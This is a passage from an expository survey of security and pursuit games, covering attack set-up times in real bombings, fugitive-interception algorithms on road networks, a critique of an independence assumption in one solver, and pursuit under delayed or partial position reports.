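Many terrorist attacks need no set-up at the target. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in the EU in 2025, including 15 stabbings and 11 bombings. A single patrol protects least against attacks such as stabbings, which have a set-up time of roughly zero.

A bomber may not stay with the bomb either. On 1 January 2025, an attacker in New Orleans left two bombs in coolers on Bourbon Street, at 1:53 and 2:20 a.m., according to Axios' *Timeline* (2025). The FBI believes he meant to set them off with a transmitter in his truck. He was exposed only while putting down each cooler, but the bombs lay in the street for much longer. In the layered graph game, the patrol can catch a person but can't find a device left behind.

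The game also assumes that the set-up time is the same at every target and that both players know it. The time could easily vary between targets if each location had its own number of waiting vertices. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) already gives each target its own value and "penetration time". An uncertain set-up time is harder to model, because the attacker's path would then depend partly on chance, and a layered graph has no chance moves.

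The Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people at the end of a concert, tests several other assumptions. The bomb exploded at 22:31 in a public room outside one of the arena's exits. The Manchester Arena Inquiry's *Volume 1* (2021) found that only one of the 22 had entered the room before 22:14, and that 11 came out of the arena into it after 22:30. A model that gives the target one fixed value can't represent how the potential death toll changed over those minutes. A modeller could add nodes that record when the device went off and let the value depend on the time, but this would make the graph larger. The attacker's values may also differ from the defender's, since, according to Europol, terrorists do not always aim for many casualties and may seek fear and psychological impact.

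The inquiry also concluded that the bomber would probably have set off his device even if security staff had confronted him, though with fewer deaths. So a patrol that arrives in time may reduce the harm without preventing it. If its arrival only halves the loss, the patrol in the two-target example with no set-up time should stand at the station seven-eighths of the time instead of five-eighths, and the attacker's expected payoff rises from 3.75 to 5.625. But an attacker who hopes to escape loses something by being caught, and *Patrol Security Game* includes a penalty for this.

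On the night of the Manchester bombing, a security supervisor checked the room between 22:09 and 22:18 but did not go up to the mezzanine where the bomber was hiding. A member of the public who had seen the bomber there reported his worries to a steward at 22:15, but the report never reached the control room. On a map with one node for the whole room, the supervisor's check would have counted as an interception.

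The bomber also watched his target. He visited the arena on 18 May, on 21 May and on the afternoon of the attack, and hid for almost an hour in a spot that the cameras didn't cover. The layered graph game leaves out any watching on the day. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, show how much a single observation can be worth. Two guards protect four targets, and the defender's payoffs are as follows:

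| | Attack on a guarded target | Attack on an unguarded target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Targets 3 and 4 | 2 | −1 |

If the attacker can't see the guards, the defender's best plan covers targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third each, for an average payoff of 0. One way to do this is to guard 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time and 3 and 4 together otherwise. But an attacker who can see whether target 1 has a guard then knows where both guards are, and the defender's payoff falls to −4/3. The best plan against this attacker always guards target 1, so that looking at it reveals nothing, and moves the other guard among the remaining targets. This plan raises the payoff to −1/3.

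This example assumes instantaneous attacks, so it overstates the danger when a bomber needs time. A patrol that has just left can return before the bomber finishes. Watching also helps an attacker less when there are many patrols. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) considers, for example, a defender who sends out 40 patrollers over a 12-hour day and an attacker who needs ten minutes and can hide for about an hour. Counting the patrollers as they pass gives this attacker only a limited advantage.

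Finally, the game treats an attack as a single plan that ends with the explosion. The New Orleans bombs never went off. At 3:15 a.m., the attacker drove his truck around a police car and into the crowd, killing 14 people (KOB, *Timeline of the New Year's Day truck attack in New Orleans*). A patrol that found both coolers would have prevented none of those deaths. In *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, Ling, Černý and colleagues (2026) study attackers who can switch paths during an attack and aim to succeed as soon as possible. They show that a defence planned against an attacker who never changes course can do arbitrarily worse than one that allows for switching.

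## Catching an attacker who is already escaping

In the bomb-planting game, a patrol that reaches the target after the explosion has failed. Real police would then try to catch the bomber, and the escape interdiction game of Zhang and colleagues models this kind of pursuit. Someone has just robbed a bank or attacked a building, the police know where, and their cars have to reach the right junctions before the attacker leaves the city. Neither side can see the other, so each plans its whole schedule at the start.

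### Two schedules and a deadline

The map has junctions joined by one-way roads, plus one extra node for the outside world, which the fugitive can reach from certain exit junctions. The fugitive has to reach that node before a fixed deadline. Both sides know the map, the traffic, the crime scene and the junction where each police car starts.

The time it takes to drive along a road depends on the traffic. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula from the Bureau of Public Roads:

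*t* = *T* × (1 + 0.15 × (*f*/*C*)⁴),

where *T* is the travel time when the road is empty, *f* is the flow of vehicles and *C* is the road's capacity. A road at capacity takes 15 per cent longer than an empty one, and a road at one and a half times its capacity takes 76 per cent longer. The flows depend on how many vehicles enter the city by each road and what share of them turns each way at every junction. The model holds both constant during the escape, so each road has one minimum travel time. Even this much traffic is more than many models include. According to *Optimising fugitive interception*, a thesis from Delft, they often assume an empty city and maximum speeds for both sides.

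The fugitive's schedule is a list of junctions with arrival times, for example "bank at minute 0, market at minute 3, bridge at minute 7". Each leg takes at least the minimum travel time, and longer if the fugitive drives slowly or pulls over. Arrival times can take any value, so the fugitive has infinitely many schedules, whereas in a layered graph everybody moves in fixed steps.

A police car's schedule lists the junctions where it stops, with an arrival and a departure time for each. The car takes the quickest route between stops and waits at each one for a whole number of short intervals of, for example, ten seconds. A police plan contains one schedule for every car.

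The police catch the fugitive if a car is at a junction when the fugitive arrives there. A fugitive who gets out scores 1 and the police score −1, and a capture gives both sides 0. The game is zero-sum, and its value to the fugitive is the probability of escape. Arrests happen only at junctions, so a fugitive who stops halfway along a road is safe there, even if a police car coming the other way drives past.

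### When it pays to slow down

Suppose a town's only exits are a bridge and a tunnel. At top speed, the fugitive reaches the bridge at minute 4 or the tunnel at minute 11, and must leave town by minute 12. One police car starts 2 minutes from the bridge and 3 minutes from the tunnel, and takes 5 minutes to drive between them.

If the fugitive always drove at top speed, the police could catch them every time by keeping their car at the bridge until minute 5 and reaching the tunnel at minute 10. But a fugitive who pulled over for a while and crossed the bridge at minute 8 would escape. The fugitive can escape at least half the time by tossing a coin to choose the bridge or the tunnel and arriving at minute 11 either way, because the car can't be in both places at once. The police can limit the chance of escape to one half by also tossing a coin to choose the bridge or the tunnel and parking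 there for the whole 12 minutes.

A fugitive gains nothing by slowing down if the car is parked. The car stays at its junction from the moment it arrives until the deadline, so a fugitive who could get through at minute 8 could also get through at minute 4. If the car needed 6 minutes to reach the bridge, the fugitive would have to get there first.

### Quick searches first

Finding the equilibrium of this game is NP-hard, by the 3-SAT argument mentioned earlier, so Zhang and colleagues use a double oracle algorithm, which they call EIGS. It has a quick search and an exact search for each side. After solving the small game in each round, it searches in this order:

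1. Look for a better police plan with the quick search. If it finds nothing, run the exact search.
2. Look for a better fugitive schedule with the quick search.
3. Run the exact search for the fugitive only if neither side has found anything new in this round.
4. Stop when that search finds nothing either.

Earlier programs for security games ran a player's exact search as soon as that player's quick search failed. This wastes time when one player's exact search is much slower than the other's, as the fugitive's is here. EIGS postpones the fugitive's exact search for as long as any faster search still makes progress.

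The quick police search is greedy. For every car and every junction, it adds up the probabilities of the fugitive schedules that the car would catch by driving there and waiting. It chooses the car and junction with the highest total, keeps the car there just long enough to catch those schedules, removes them from the list and repeats from the car's new position. It stops when no move would catch any more schedules.

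The quick fugitive search adapts Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, using the probability of capture so far instead of distance. It works outwards from the crime scene, always extending the route with the lowest risk, and picks the safest arrival time at each new junction. Once a route has met a police plan, the search removes that plan so it can't count against the fugitive twice. But the search keeps only the safest route found so far to each junction. It may discard a slightly riskier route that would have been safer overall, because the fugitive's future risk depends on which police plans the route has already met. This is also why routes need memory in the two-fork example. Only the exact search, a mixed-integer linear program, can rule out such mistakes.

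### One junction per car

The exact searches are still too slow for large maps. A second algorithm, RedAD, solves a reduced game in which each police car drives to one junction and stays there, and the fugitive always travels at top speed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the fugitive to top speed does not reduce the chance of escape when the police cars park at junctions. If the fugitive follows the route of any slower schedule but drives each leg as fast as possible, they reach every junction no later than in the original schedule. A parked car catches the fugitive only if it got to the junction first, so arriving earlier can turn a capture into an escape but never the reverse. The fast schedule is therefore at least as good against every police plan of this kind, and the escape probability computed for the reduced game still holds if the real fugitive slows down or stops.

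The restriction on the police can lower their chance of catching the fugitive. It doesn't in the example with the bridge and the tunnel, because a coin toss between two parking places is already optimal. But suppose the fugitive needs another seven minutes after the bridge to leave the city, and so must cross it by minute 5 to be out by minute 12. A car that waits at the bridge until minute 5 and then drives to the tunnel always catches the fugitive, while a parked car still succeeds only half the time.

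RedAD also shrinks the map before the exact search for the fugitive's route. At any point in the algorithm, the police use only some junctions, and the fugitive can drive through the others without risk. RedAD removes junctions that the fugitive can reach, or escape from, without passing a police position, and replaces them with direct links that take as long as the quickest safe route. If a safe route leads all the way out, the search ends.

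### Tests on simulated grids

Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms on random road grids. The standard case had 8×8 junctions, 10 exits chosen at random from the border and four police cars spread over the map, with the crime scene in the centre. Each street between neighbouring junctions existed with probability 0.4 and each diagonal with probability 0.2. They then varied the grid size, the street density, and the number of exits and cars, averaging 30 samples per data point.

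The main comparison was with Rugged, an earlier method for urban security games that places police on the attacker's route without considering travel times. Zhang and colleagues tested each method against a fugitive who makes the exact best response to the police strategy. In every test, the fugitive was most likely to escape under Rugged and least likely under EIGS. RedAD came close to EIGS, so on these grids the police lose little by parking each car at one junction. In most cases, RedAD also clearly beat a version of EIGS without exact searches. Rugged's poor results show that travel times matter, but it is a weak baseline for a method designed around them.

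Traffic lights and jams will make travel times in a real chase differ from the plan. In a separate test with 5, 10 and 15 per cent noise in the travel times, EIGS did worse as the noise increased but still beat Rugged.

With the older order of searches, the algorithm couldn't handle the 8×8 grid. RedAD solved grids of up to 18×18 (324 junctions), a size Zhang and colleagues consider realistic because police forces usually patrol their own wards. Speed matters more in a pursuit than for an airport schedule, which the police can compute the day before. According to *Graph coarsening for fugitive interception*, the police have at most a few minutes to decide where to send their cars.

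### A copy of the map for every moment

Later solvers try to save time with layered graphs, in which each layer is a time step, so a road that takes three steps to drive leads to a junction three layers later. Samanta (2025), in *Design of A-Star based heuristic algorithm for efficient interdiction in multi-Layer networks*, searches such a graph for a police route. The method scores each junction at each time step by the probability that the fugitive is there then, plus an estimate of how many other fugitive routes the police car could still intercept afterwards.

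It found the same plan as Zhang and colleagues' exact program, in about 0.04 seconds instead of 0.34. But the test was very easy. The map had six junctions, and the fugitive took one of three routes with fixed probabilities, reaching the same exit at time 4, 5 or 6. Any car that gets to the exit by time 4 and waits there catches the fugitive on every route. The fugitive never responds to the police, so the method covers only one of the searches that a full solver needs.

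The MLN-EIGS framework covers both sides. Samanta, Kimura and colleagues introduced it in *Solving a Stackelberg game on transportation networks in a dynamic crime scenario* (2024) and tested it on more cases in *MLN-EIGS* (2026). Both papers set up a Stackelberg game, in which the police commit first. In the 2026 paper's model, the two players' payoffs always add up to 1. Subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change strategy, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, although the paper calls it more realistic than one, and it makes no difference that the police commit first.

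MLN-EIGS replaces the police's exact search with a greedy one. Each fugitive route gets a colour, and the police car keeps driving to the nearest point with a colour it hasn't yet covered. If time runs out before it has covered every colour, the method plans another police route for the remaining ones. Samanta and colleagues give no guarantee of how close the resulting plan comes to the best one.

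### Multiplying the chances of getting past each junction

MLN-EIGS handles the fugitive's side with a calculation that appears both exact and fast. For each junction *n* and time *t*, it adds up the probabilities of all the police plans that have a car there at that time, giving a total *P*(*n*, *t*). It then takes the fugitive's chance of escape along a route to be the product of 1 − *P*(*n*, *t*) over every junction on the way.

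Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If each junction *n* and time *t* has a weight of −log(1 − *P*(*n*, *t*)), the route with the lowest total weight has the largest product. Dijkstra's algorithm finds this route quickly without a mixed-integer program. Samanta and colleagues therefore call this an exact search for the fugitive's best response.

But the product is not the fugitive's real chance of escape, because the police draw one plan at the start, which fixes where the cars will be at every junction. Suppose an upper road and a lower road each have two junctions, and a side street lets the fugitive change roads between the first junction and the second. The police toss one coin to decide whether their two cars block both junctions on the upper road or both on the lower. Every junction has a car with probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4 for any route.

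| Fugitive's route | Real chance of escape | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Upper road all the way | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Lower road all the way | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Upper road, then lower | 0 | 1/4 |
| Lower road, then upper | 0 | 1/4 |

As in the two-fork example, a fugitive who has passed the first junction should stay on the same road. Multiplying the chances of passing each junction would be right only if the police tossed a coin separately for each pair of junctions. On roads with five junctions each, multiplying would put the escape chance of a fugitive who stays on one road at about 3 per cent instead of the correct 50.

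The error makes the police look too strong when one plan covers several junctions on a route, and too weak when different plans cover different junctions. It also affects the search. In this example, the algorithm doesn't rank a route with an even chance of escape above one that always fails. If it picks a route it already has, it concludes that the fugitive can't improve.

This explains how MLN-EIGS can quickly solve a problem that is normally hard. Taking logarithms turns a game that ends as soon as the police meet the attacker into one with additive payoffs, for which Černý and colleagues also have a fast method. This works only because the product leaves out correlations between the police officers' positions.

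Samanta and colleagues explicitly assume that captures at different junctions and times are independent, given the police's mixed strategy, so that they can solve the model. The 2024 paper calls this a standard assumption. Independence would be reasonable if officers at each checkpoint had a separate chance of overlooking the fugitive, but in this game officers at the right junction at the right time always make the arrest.

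A further problem is that the linear program that chooses the police strategy can't use the product, because the product is not a weighted sum of the probabilities of the police plans. The program presumably uses the real chances of capture instead, in which case the two halves of the algorithm score the same route differently.

### The Kolkata results

Both papers tested MLN-EIGS on the road network of central Kolkata, which has 461 junctions and 1,020 one-way roads. The benchmark used the two exact searches of Zhang and colleagues. In the six cases of the 2024 paper, the benchmark caught the fugitive every time and took 21 to 24 minutes, while MLN-EIGS took 25 to 142 seconds. MLN-EIGS matched the benchmark in five cases and never caught the fugitive in the sixth.

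The 2026 paper reports 25 cases, which fall into three groups:

| Result | Cases | Capture probability, exact solver | Capture score, MLN-EIGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route out before the deadline | 13 | None given | 0.396 to 0.907 |
| Both solvers agree | 7 | 0 or 1 | The same |
| Solvers disagree | 5 | 1 | 0.615 to 0.914 |

Samanta and colleagues conclude that MLN-EIGS closely matches the exact solver and is much faster. It was about 2 to 11 times faster in the 12 cases where the fugitive could get out, but the evidence that its results are nearly as good is weaker than they suggest. At the largest gap, 0.385, the exact solver always catches the fugitive, while the reported rate for MLN-EIGS is only about six times in ten. In the 13 cases where the fugitive can't get out in time, the police always succeed, so a score of 0.396 can't be the chance of stopping an escape.

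Cases 2 and 4 have identical inputs, but MLN-EIGS scores 0.615 in one and 1 in the other. Cases 19 and 21 also have identical inputs, with scores of 1 and 0.792. The 2024 paper mentions a random first route for the fugitive, which could explain the different scores but not why the running times in each pair agree to the millisecond.

In 16 of the 25 cases, a police car starts at the crime scene. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases as trivial, since the police catch the fugitive at once. In the six of these cases where there is a way out, the exact solver always gives a capture probability of 1, but MLN-EIGS gives less than 1 in three of them, probably because it attaches the risk at each junction to the roads leading into it. No road leads into the starting point at time zero, so MLN-EIGS doesn't count a car waiting there.

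Without the repeats and the cases with a car at the scene, five different cases with a way out remain. In three, both solvers find that the police can't catch the fugitive. In the other two, the police always catch the fugitive with the exact solver's strategy. MLN-EIGS scores 0.796 in one of these, and two identical runs on the other scored 0.615 and 1.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from multiplying the probabilities, because Samanta and colleagues report scores based on the product and don't recompute them with the real capture probabilities. Recomputing would be quick, since the exact solver needed at most about 15 seconds for a whole game in any of these 25 cases. The product is furthest from the real probability when the police randomise, and they never needed to in these cases. Wherever there was a way out, the exact capture probability was either 1, in which case a single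 fixed police plan is enough, or 0, in which case no plan helps. The Kolkata results therefore can't show that the multiplication is harmless.

### Learned strategies on city maps

Other researchers train neural networks by having police and fugitive play each other many times. *GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a common platform for comparing such methods, and can model games with and without live tracking. In its main tests, the fugitive picks an exit and a route in advance, and all roads take equally long to travel.

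Four learning methods did well on small city maps. On a map of Mumbai with 71 junctions, three of them scored above 0.92 for the police, where 1 means that the fugitive never gets out. On a map of Manhattan with 620 junctions, the best score was 0.59, and around Times Square no method scored above 0.005. Without a known optimum for the map, we can't tell whether a score near zero means that the methods failed or that nobody could stop the fugitive from those starting positions. The high scores also somewhat overstate how well the police would do, because the platform averages over a random sample of routes to each exit and then takes the worst exit for the police, whereas a clever fugitive would take the best route to that exit.

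Here too, police strategies trained on roads of equal length did much worse when Zhuang and colleagues gave the roads different travel times. They also trained a police strategy directly on real road lengths in Mumbai. In 1,000 simulated games against each type of opponent, it caught 2 per cent of fugitives using a learned strategy and none of those who took the shortest way out. A simple rule that sends each car to the most threatened exit it can reach fastest caught all the fugitives who took the shortest way out, but only 2.9 per cent of those using a learned strategy.

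The learning methods also scale poorly because they list every possible fugitive route before training starts. On a 30×30 grid, they were still listing routes after two days. The double oracle algorithm avoids this by adding routes only when they help, although Zhang and colleagues' largest grid was 18×18.

### What the police have to know

The game assumes that the police know the crime scene and all the exits, and that the fugitive wants to leave the city before the deadline. It doesn't cover a fugitive who hides in a friend's flat until the roadblocks come down. Except in experiments that change this, the game also assumes that the police travel faster than the fugitive because they can get around some of the traffic. This assumption matters a great deal because the junctions the police can reach in time depend on their quickest car, and it will sometimes be wrong in a narrow street full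 of stationary vehicles.

The game doesn't need data on how fugitives choose their routes, because the equilibrium guards against the worst case. This is useful because no such data exist, according to van Droffelaar, Kwakkel and colleagues (2025) in *The Effect of Models of Fugitive Behavior on Police Interception Strategies*. They instead simulated two kinds of fugitive on real road networks. A "cool" fugitive avoids cameras, treating each one as a 30-second delay. A "hot" fugitive is under stress, dislikes red lights and prefers wide, fast roads. For each kind, they looked for where to park police cars to intercept the most simulated routes.

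In the Dutch city of Utrecht, police positions that worked well against one kind of fugitive often worked badly against the other, while in Winterswijk, a small town with few roads out, the same positions worked for both. In a city with many equally good roads, police who rely on a guess about the fugitive's habits may park in the wrong place. An equilibrium plan avoids that risk but may waste cars on roads that no real fugitive would take.

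Finally, the payoff depends only on capture. The police get the same payoff for catching a bank robber as for catching a mass murderer, and the harm already done is left out. This is reasonable for the chase itself, because the harm is the same whether or not the police catch the attacker, so including it wouldn't change where the cars should go. But it matters if a police force has to divide its budget between preventing attacks and chasing attackers, or if attackers think about their escape before they choose a target. Suppose one bank branch holds 10 and offers a 30 per cent chance of escape, while another holds 6 and offers 60 per cent. A robber who gets nothing if caught expects 3 from the first and 3.6 from the second, and so robs the second even though it holds less money.

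## Pursuit with late or incomplete position reports

In the escape game of the previous section, neither side learns anything after the chase begins. Real police often get reports of a fugitive's position from a helicopter, a witness or a GPS tag, and can redirect their cars. These reports can raise the chance of capture from one half to certainty or leave it unchanged, depending mainly on when they arrive.

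### What one report is worth

Suppose a robber can leave town by a north road or a south road, and either takes 10 minutes. One police car stands midway between the exits, 4 minutes from each. Without any reports of the robber's position, the police catch the robber half the time, as in the example with the bridge and the tunnel.

Now suppose a witness reports at minute 5 which road the robber is on. The car can wait for the report and still reach the right exit at minute 9, so the report raises the chance of capture from 0.5 to 1.

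The same report must arrive by minute 6 to be useful. At minute 7, the robber is 3 minutes from leaving town, and the car can't be within 3 minutes of both exits because they are 8 minutes apart.

Reports can also go missing or be wrong. If one report in five never arrives, the police succeed every time with a report and half the time without one, so their overall chance of success is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If every report arrives but one in five names the wrong road, the police should still follow the reports, and their chance of success is 0.8. A missing report does less damage because the police know they don't have it.

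A link road just beyond the witness would let the robber cross over and reach the other exit at minute 12. A robber who knows about the witness could then cross half the time, so the report would no longer help to predict the exit and the chance of capture would fall back to 0.5. The police would still catch a robber who doesn't know about the witness and drives straight on. A second report at minute 6, after the link road, would make capture certain whether or not the robber knows about the witness.

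### Live tracking in a street network

A GPS tag on a fleeing car can send the police its position every 3 to 5 seconds. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2019) built a game called NEST around such tags in *Optimal Interdiction of Urban Criminals with the Aid of Real-Time Information*. As in the escape game, the fugitive picks a whole route in advance and can't see the police, and arrests happen only at junctions. But here time moves in equal steps, as in a layered graph. At each step, the officers know every junction the fugitive has visited, and each officer then stays put or moves to a neighbouring junction.

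A police strategy gives the probabilities of the officers' next moves for every combination of their positions and the fugitive's path so far. Ten officers with four possible moves each have more than a million joint moves from a single combination of positions.

Zhang and colleagues show that police who ignore the tag can lose almost all their chance of catching the fugitive. In the paper's appendix, *n* separate routes lead to *n* exits, each two steps long, and one officer stands a single step from every exit. Without tracking, the officer catches the fugitive with probability 1/*n*, but with tracking the officer can wait one step, see which route the fugitive took and always succeed. The example is as favourable to tracking as possible, since the officer can still reach every exit after learning the route.

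The game is hard to solve even with tracking. Before the fugitive commits to an exit, the officers have to spread out so that at least one of them can respond to each exit. Each possible post covers some of the exits, and deciding whether a given number of posts can cover them all is the set cover problem. Zhang and colleagues use this standard hard problem to prove that finding the equilibrium is NP-hard.

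### Turning the pursuit game into a linear program

A linear program can't handle the police's problem when it is written in the obvious way, with a separate probability for each decision, because those probabilities have to be multiplied. If a car waits with probability *a* and then goes north with probability *b*, the chance that it does both is *ab*, a product of two unknowns. A longer chase multiplies many unknowns together.

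Zhang and colleagues instead use one unknown for each situation and move. A situation *s* consists of the officers' current positions and the fugitive's path so far. The unknown *f*(*s*, *l*) is the probability that the police reach *s* and then move to positions *l*, if the fugitive's route begins with the path in *s*. These probabilities form a flow, as in the additive layered graph games.

For each fugitive route, the chance of capture is the sum of the flows into the situations where an officer catches a fugitive on that route. The police solve a linear program that maximises a number *U*, subject to *U* being no larger than the chance of capture on any route. They then find the probability of each move by dividing the flow for the sequence ending in that move by the flow for the sequence before it. If the flow for "wait, then go north" is 0.3 and the car waits with probability 0.6, it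 should go north half the times it has waited.

In the all-or-nothing games with fixed routes, flows failed because they didn't record which moves belonged together. Here each situation contains the fugitive's whole path, and a capture ends the game, so the flows keep all the information that matters. But the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of the chase.

Zhang and colleagues therefore start with a few situations and add more as the police's best responses require them, much as the double oracle does. Their search for a best response skips any joint move that could not beat the best one found so far, even if the police then caught every fugitive still within reach. When the search finds a position from which the police are certain to win, it reuses the winning plan wherever the fugitive has the same routes left and the officers who matter stand in the same places.

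Tests of the solver on random grids, usually with four officers and ten exits, compared it with a timed police strategy that used no live information. Tracking raised the chance of capture substantially. That chance didn't fall as the grids grew, because a larger grid gives the fugitive more routes but also gives the police more time to watch. On a map of all of Manhattan, with 702 junctions, 1,216 links, seven exits and four officers, tracking again gave a clear advantage in 30 cases with different starting positions.

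Police do less well in practice than in the game. In an urban trial that Zhang and colleagues cite, police using GPS tags caught 61 per cent of the drivers. In the game, traffic never delays officers, and every encounter ends in an arrest.

The game also assumes that enough reinforcements arrive by the time limit to seal the town. Police can't be sure how long that will take, and a wrong guess can make capture less likely. Zhuang and colleagues trained their four learning methods for a chase of four steps on a 7×7 grid where perfect play always catches the fugitive. Three scored at least 0.98. When the chase could last eight steps, none of the four scored above 0.27. Part of that drop may be unavoidable, since a longer chase gives the fugitive more ways to escape.

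In the NEST equilibrium, the fugitive knows about the tag and the police's rule for reacting to it, so its guarantee also holds against a fugitive who knows neither. It doesn't hold against one who removes the tag or can see the police cars.

### Keeping track of where the fugitive might be

In many chases, the pursuer gets only late or incomplete reports of the fugitive's position. In *Pursuit on a Graph under Partial Information from Sensors* (2016), a pursuer who sets out late learns whether the fugitive has passed a junction only by going there and reading a sensor. In *Optimal Intermittent Sensing for Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2023), the pursuer can ask a radar station for the fugitive's position only a limited number of times, while the fugitive always sees the pursuer.

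Zhuang and colleagues observe that police usually assume the fugitive can see them, since they don't know what the fugitive is capable of. In *R2PS*, by Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), the fugitive sees the whole map and also learns each of the pursuers' moves before choosing a reply. According to *Seeing is not believing in limited visibility cops and robbers* (2025), research in its branch of mathematics usually assumes an even stronger opponent, a robber who knows everything the cops will do and so never runs into them by accident.

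The pursuers in R2PS are told the fugitive's position only at the start. After that, they see the fugitive only when it is within a short distance, usually two junctions. There are no exits, and the pursuers win if one of them gets next to the fugitive within 128 steps.

The pursuers keep a list of the junctions where the fugitive could be. At each step they add every neighbouring junction, then cross out those they can see are empty. If they spot the fugitive, the list shrinks to that one junction.

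A fugitive was last seen at corner 5 of a street with nine corners, while a police car stands at corner 9. After one step the fugitive could be at 4, 5 or 6. The car has moved to 8, where the officers can see that corner 6 is empty, so 4 and 5 remain. After another step the fugitive could be at 3, 4, 5 or 6. The car has moved to 7, where the officers can rule out 5 and 6, which leaves 3 and 4.

The pursuers also assign each place a probability, called a belief. Since they don't know how the fugitive chooses, they assume that every move, including staying put, is equally likely. In the street example, the beliefs after the first step are 1/2 each for corners 4 and 5. After the second step, they are 1/3 for corner 3 and 2/3 for corner 4.

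To turn beliefs into moves, Lu and colleagues first compute a table *D*. For every combination of positions, it gives the number of steps the pursuers need to catch a perfect fugitive when everybody can see everybody. The computation works backwards from the positions where the chase is over. They then compare two ways of using the table. The cautious rule prepares for the worst place on the list. The averaging rule picks the new positions *p*′ that minimise

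Σ *b*(*e*) × max *D*(*p*′, *e*′),

where the sum runs over the possible places *e*, *b*(*e*) is the belief in each, and the maximum is over the places *e*′ to which the fugitive could move next.

Recomputing the table for two pursuers and 1,000 junctions takes more than two minutes, which is too long if a blocked street changes the map during a chase. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose moves based on the pursuers' positions, the list and the beliefs. They trained it on 300 other maps, using the table-based rules as a guide. The network takes about a hundredth of a second per move on a graphics card.

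The table below gives success rates for two pursuers who can see two junctions away. They face the fugitive that plays perfectly according to the table *D* in every column but the last, where they face one that Lu and colleagues trained specifically to beat the network.

| Map | Cautious rule | Averaging rule | Neural network | Network against its trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 grid | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
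| Times Square | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| The Bund, Shanghai | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sagrada Família, Barcelona | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The averaging rule beat the cautious one on all ten test maps. When the fugitive could be in many places, the worst case looks bad whatever the pursuers do, so the cautious rule tends to make them stand still. Knowing where the fugitive is helps little unless the police also cut off the ways out. Pursuers who could always see the fugitive but simply took the shortest path towards them did far worse than either rule, succeeding at most 8 per cent of the time on nine maps and 29 per cent at the Eiffel Tower.

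Pursuers do much better when they can see farther. With the averaging rule and a range of six junctions instead of two, they always won on every map. Adding pursuers also helps. On the map of the Bund, the network's success rate rose from 0.25 with two pursuers to 0.99 with four.

The network did better than the averaging rule on seven of the ten maps and worse on the three hardest. At Times Square, its success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.27 once the opponent had learned to exploit it (last column). This is a reason for caution about Lu and colleagues' description of their strategies as robust in the worst case. The opponent's training may also miss the best way to beat the network, so the true worst case could be lower still.

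When the pursuers updated their beliefs every second step instead of every step, their success rate against the trained opponent fell from 1.00 to 0.60 on the grid. At the Bund, their success rate rose from 0.23 to 0.54 when they knew how the fugitive chose moves instead of assuming that all moves were equally likely.

### Knowing only where an attacker was

In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) study a reach-avoid game, in which attackers on an open plane try to reach a target area before defenders catch them. Each defender receives accurate reports of the attackers' positions, but only after a fixed delay τ. An attacker who can't reach the target tries to get as close to it as possible.

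The defender receives no position report before time τ, so the model makes the defender stand still until then. This is a little harsh, since a real guard could at least start walking towards the target.

The theory also requires the defender to be faster than the attacker. If the attacker is at least as fast and the defender has to touch the attacker to make a capture, the attacker is certain to reach some targets, such as the far side of a long straight border. Extra speed isn't enough, because a chasing defender can at best reach the place where the attacker was τ ago, and the attacker may since have moved a distance *v*τ, where *v* is the attacker's speed. The defender's capture radius, the distance at which a capture counts, must therefore be larger than *v*τ, or the defender could follow the attacker forever without capturing it.

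Under these conditions, the attacker can safely reach a point if

(attacker's distance)/*v* ≤ τ + (defender's distance − *r*)/*w*,

where *r* is the capture radius and *w* the defender's speed. The delay works exactly like a head start of τ, or like a capture radius shorter by *w*τ. If a safe point lies inside the target, the attacker wins. If not, both sides should run at full speed to the safe point nearest the target, where the capture takes place.

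In one simulation the defender has speed 1 and the attacker 0.5, and the delay τ and capture radius *r* are both 0.2. The delay cancels the capture radius, so the defender does no better than one with perfect information who has to touch the attacker. The attacker gets within 1.34 units of the target, compared with about 1.45 under the same formula without the delay. A defender who always heads for the attacker's last reported position would let the attacker get within 1.26, so misusing old information here loses almost as much distance as the delay itself.

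A second defender can help even if its information arrives later than the first's. In another simulation, a defender with a delay of 0.3 keeps the attacker 0.936 from the target, one with a delay of 0.9 keeps the attacker 0.800 away, and the two together keep the attacker 0.945 away. Against a single attacker, at most two defenders determine the result.

Zhao and colleagues assume that everyone knows the delay, arguing that an attacker could work it out from the defender's standard equipment or by scouting beforehand. Such an attacker can predict where the defender will be for the next τ units of time, because the defender's moves during that period depend only on where the attacker has already been. The defender's strategy is safe against this attacker, and so also against one who misjudges the delay.

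## When time has a price: supply runs and long stays

In the escape games of the last two sections, a fugitive gets the same payoff for escaping at once as for escaping one minute before the deadline. But time matters to a supply convoy, whose cargo loses value with every hour on the road, and to a spy, who gains by staying. Černý and colleagues model both cases by adding exits and a single number, the delay factor, to their layered graph game.

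### The delay factor

An attacker who leaves safely at time *t* gets γᵗ, where γ is the delay factor. An attacker who is caught by the patrol or is still on the map when time runs out gets nothing. If γ is 1, the time of departure doesn't matter and the game is an ordinary pursuit with exits. If γ is below 1, each extra step reduces the payoff, and Černý and colleagues call the game logistical interdiction. If γ is above 1, each extra step increases the payoff, and they call it a persistent threat game.

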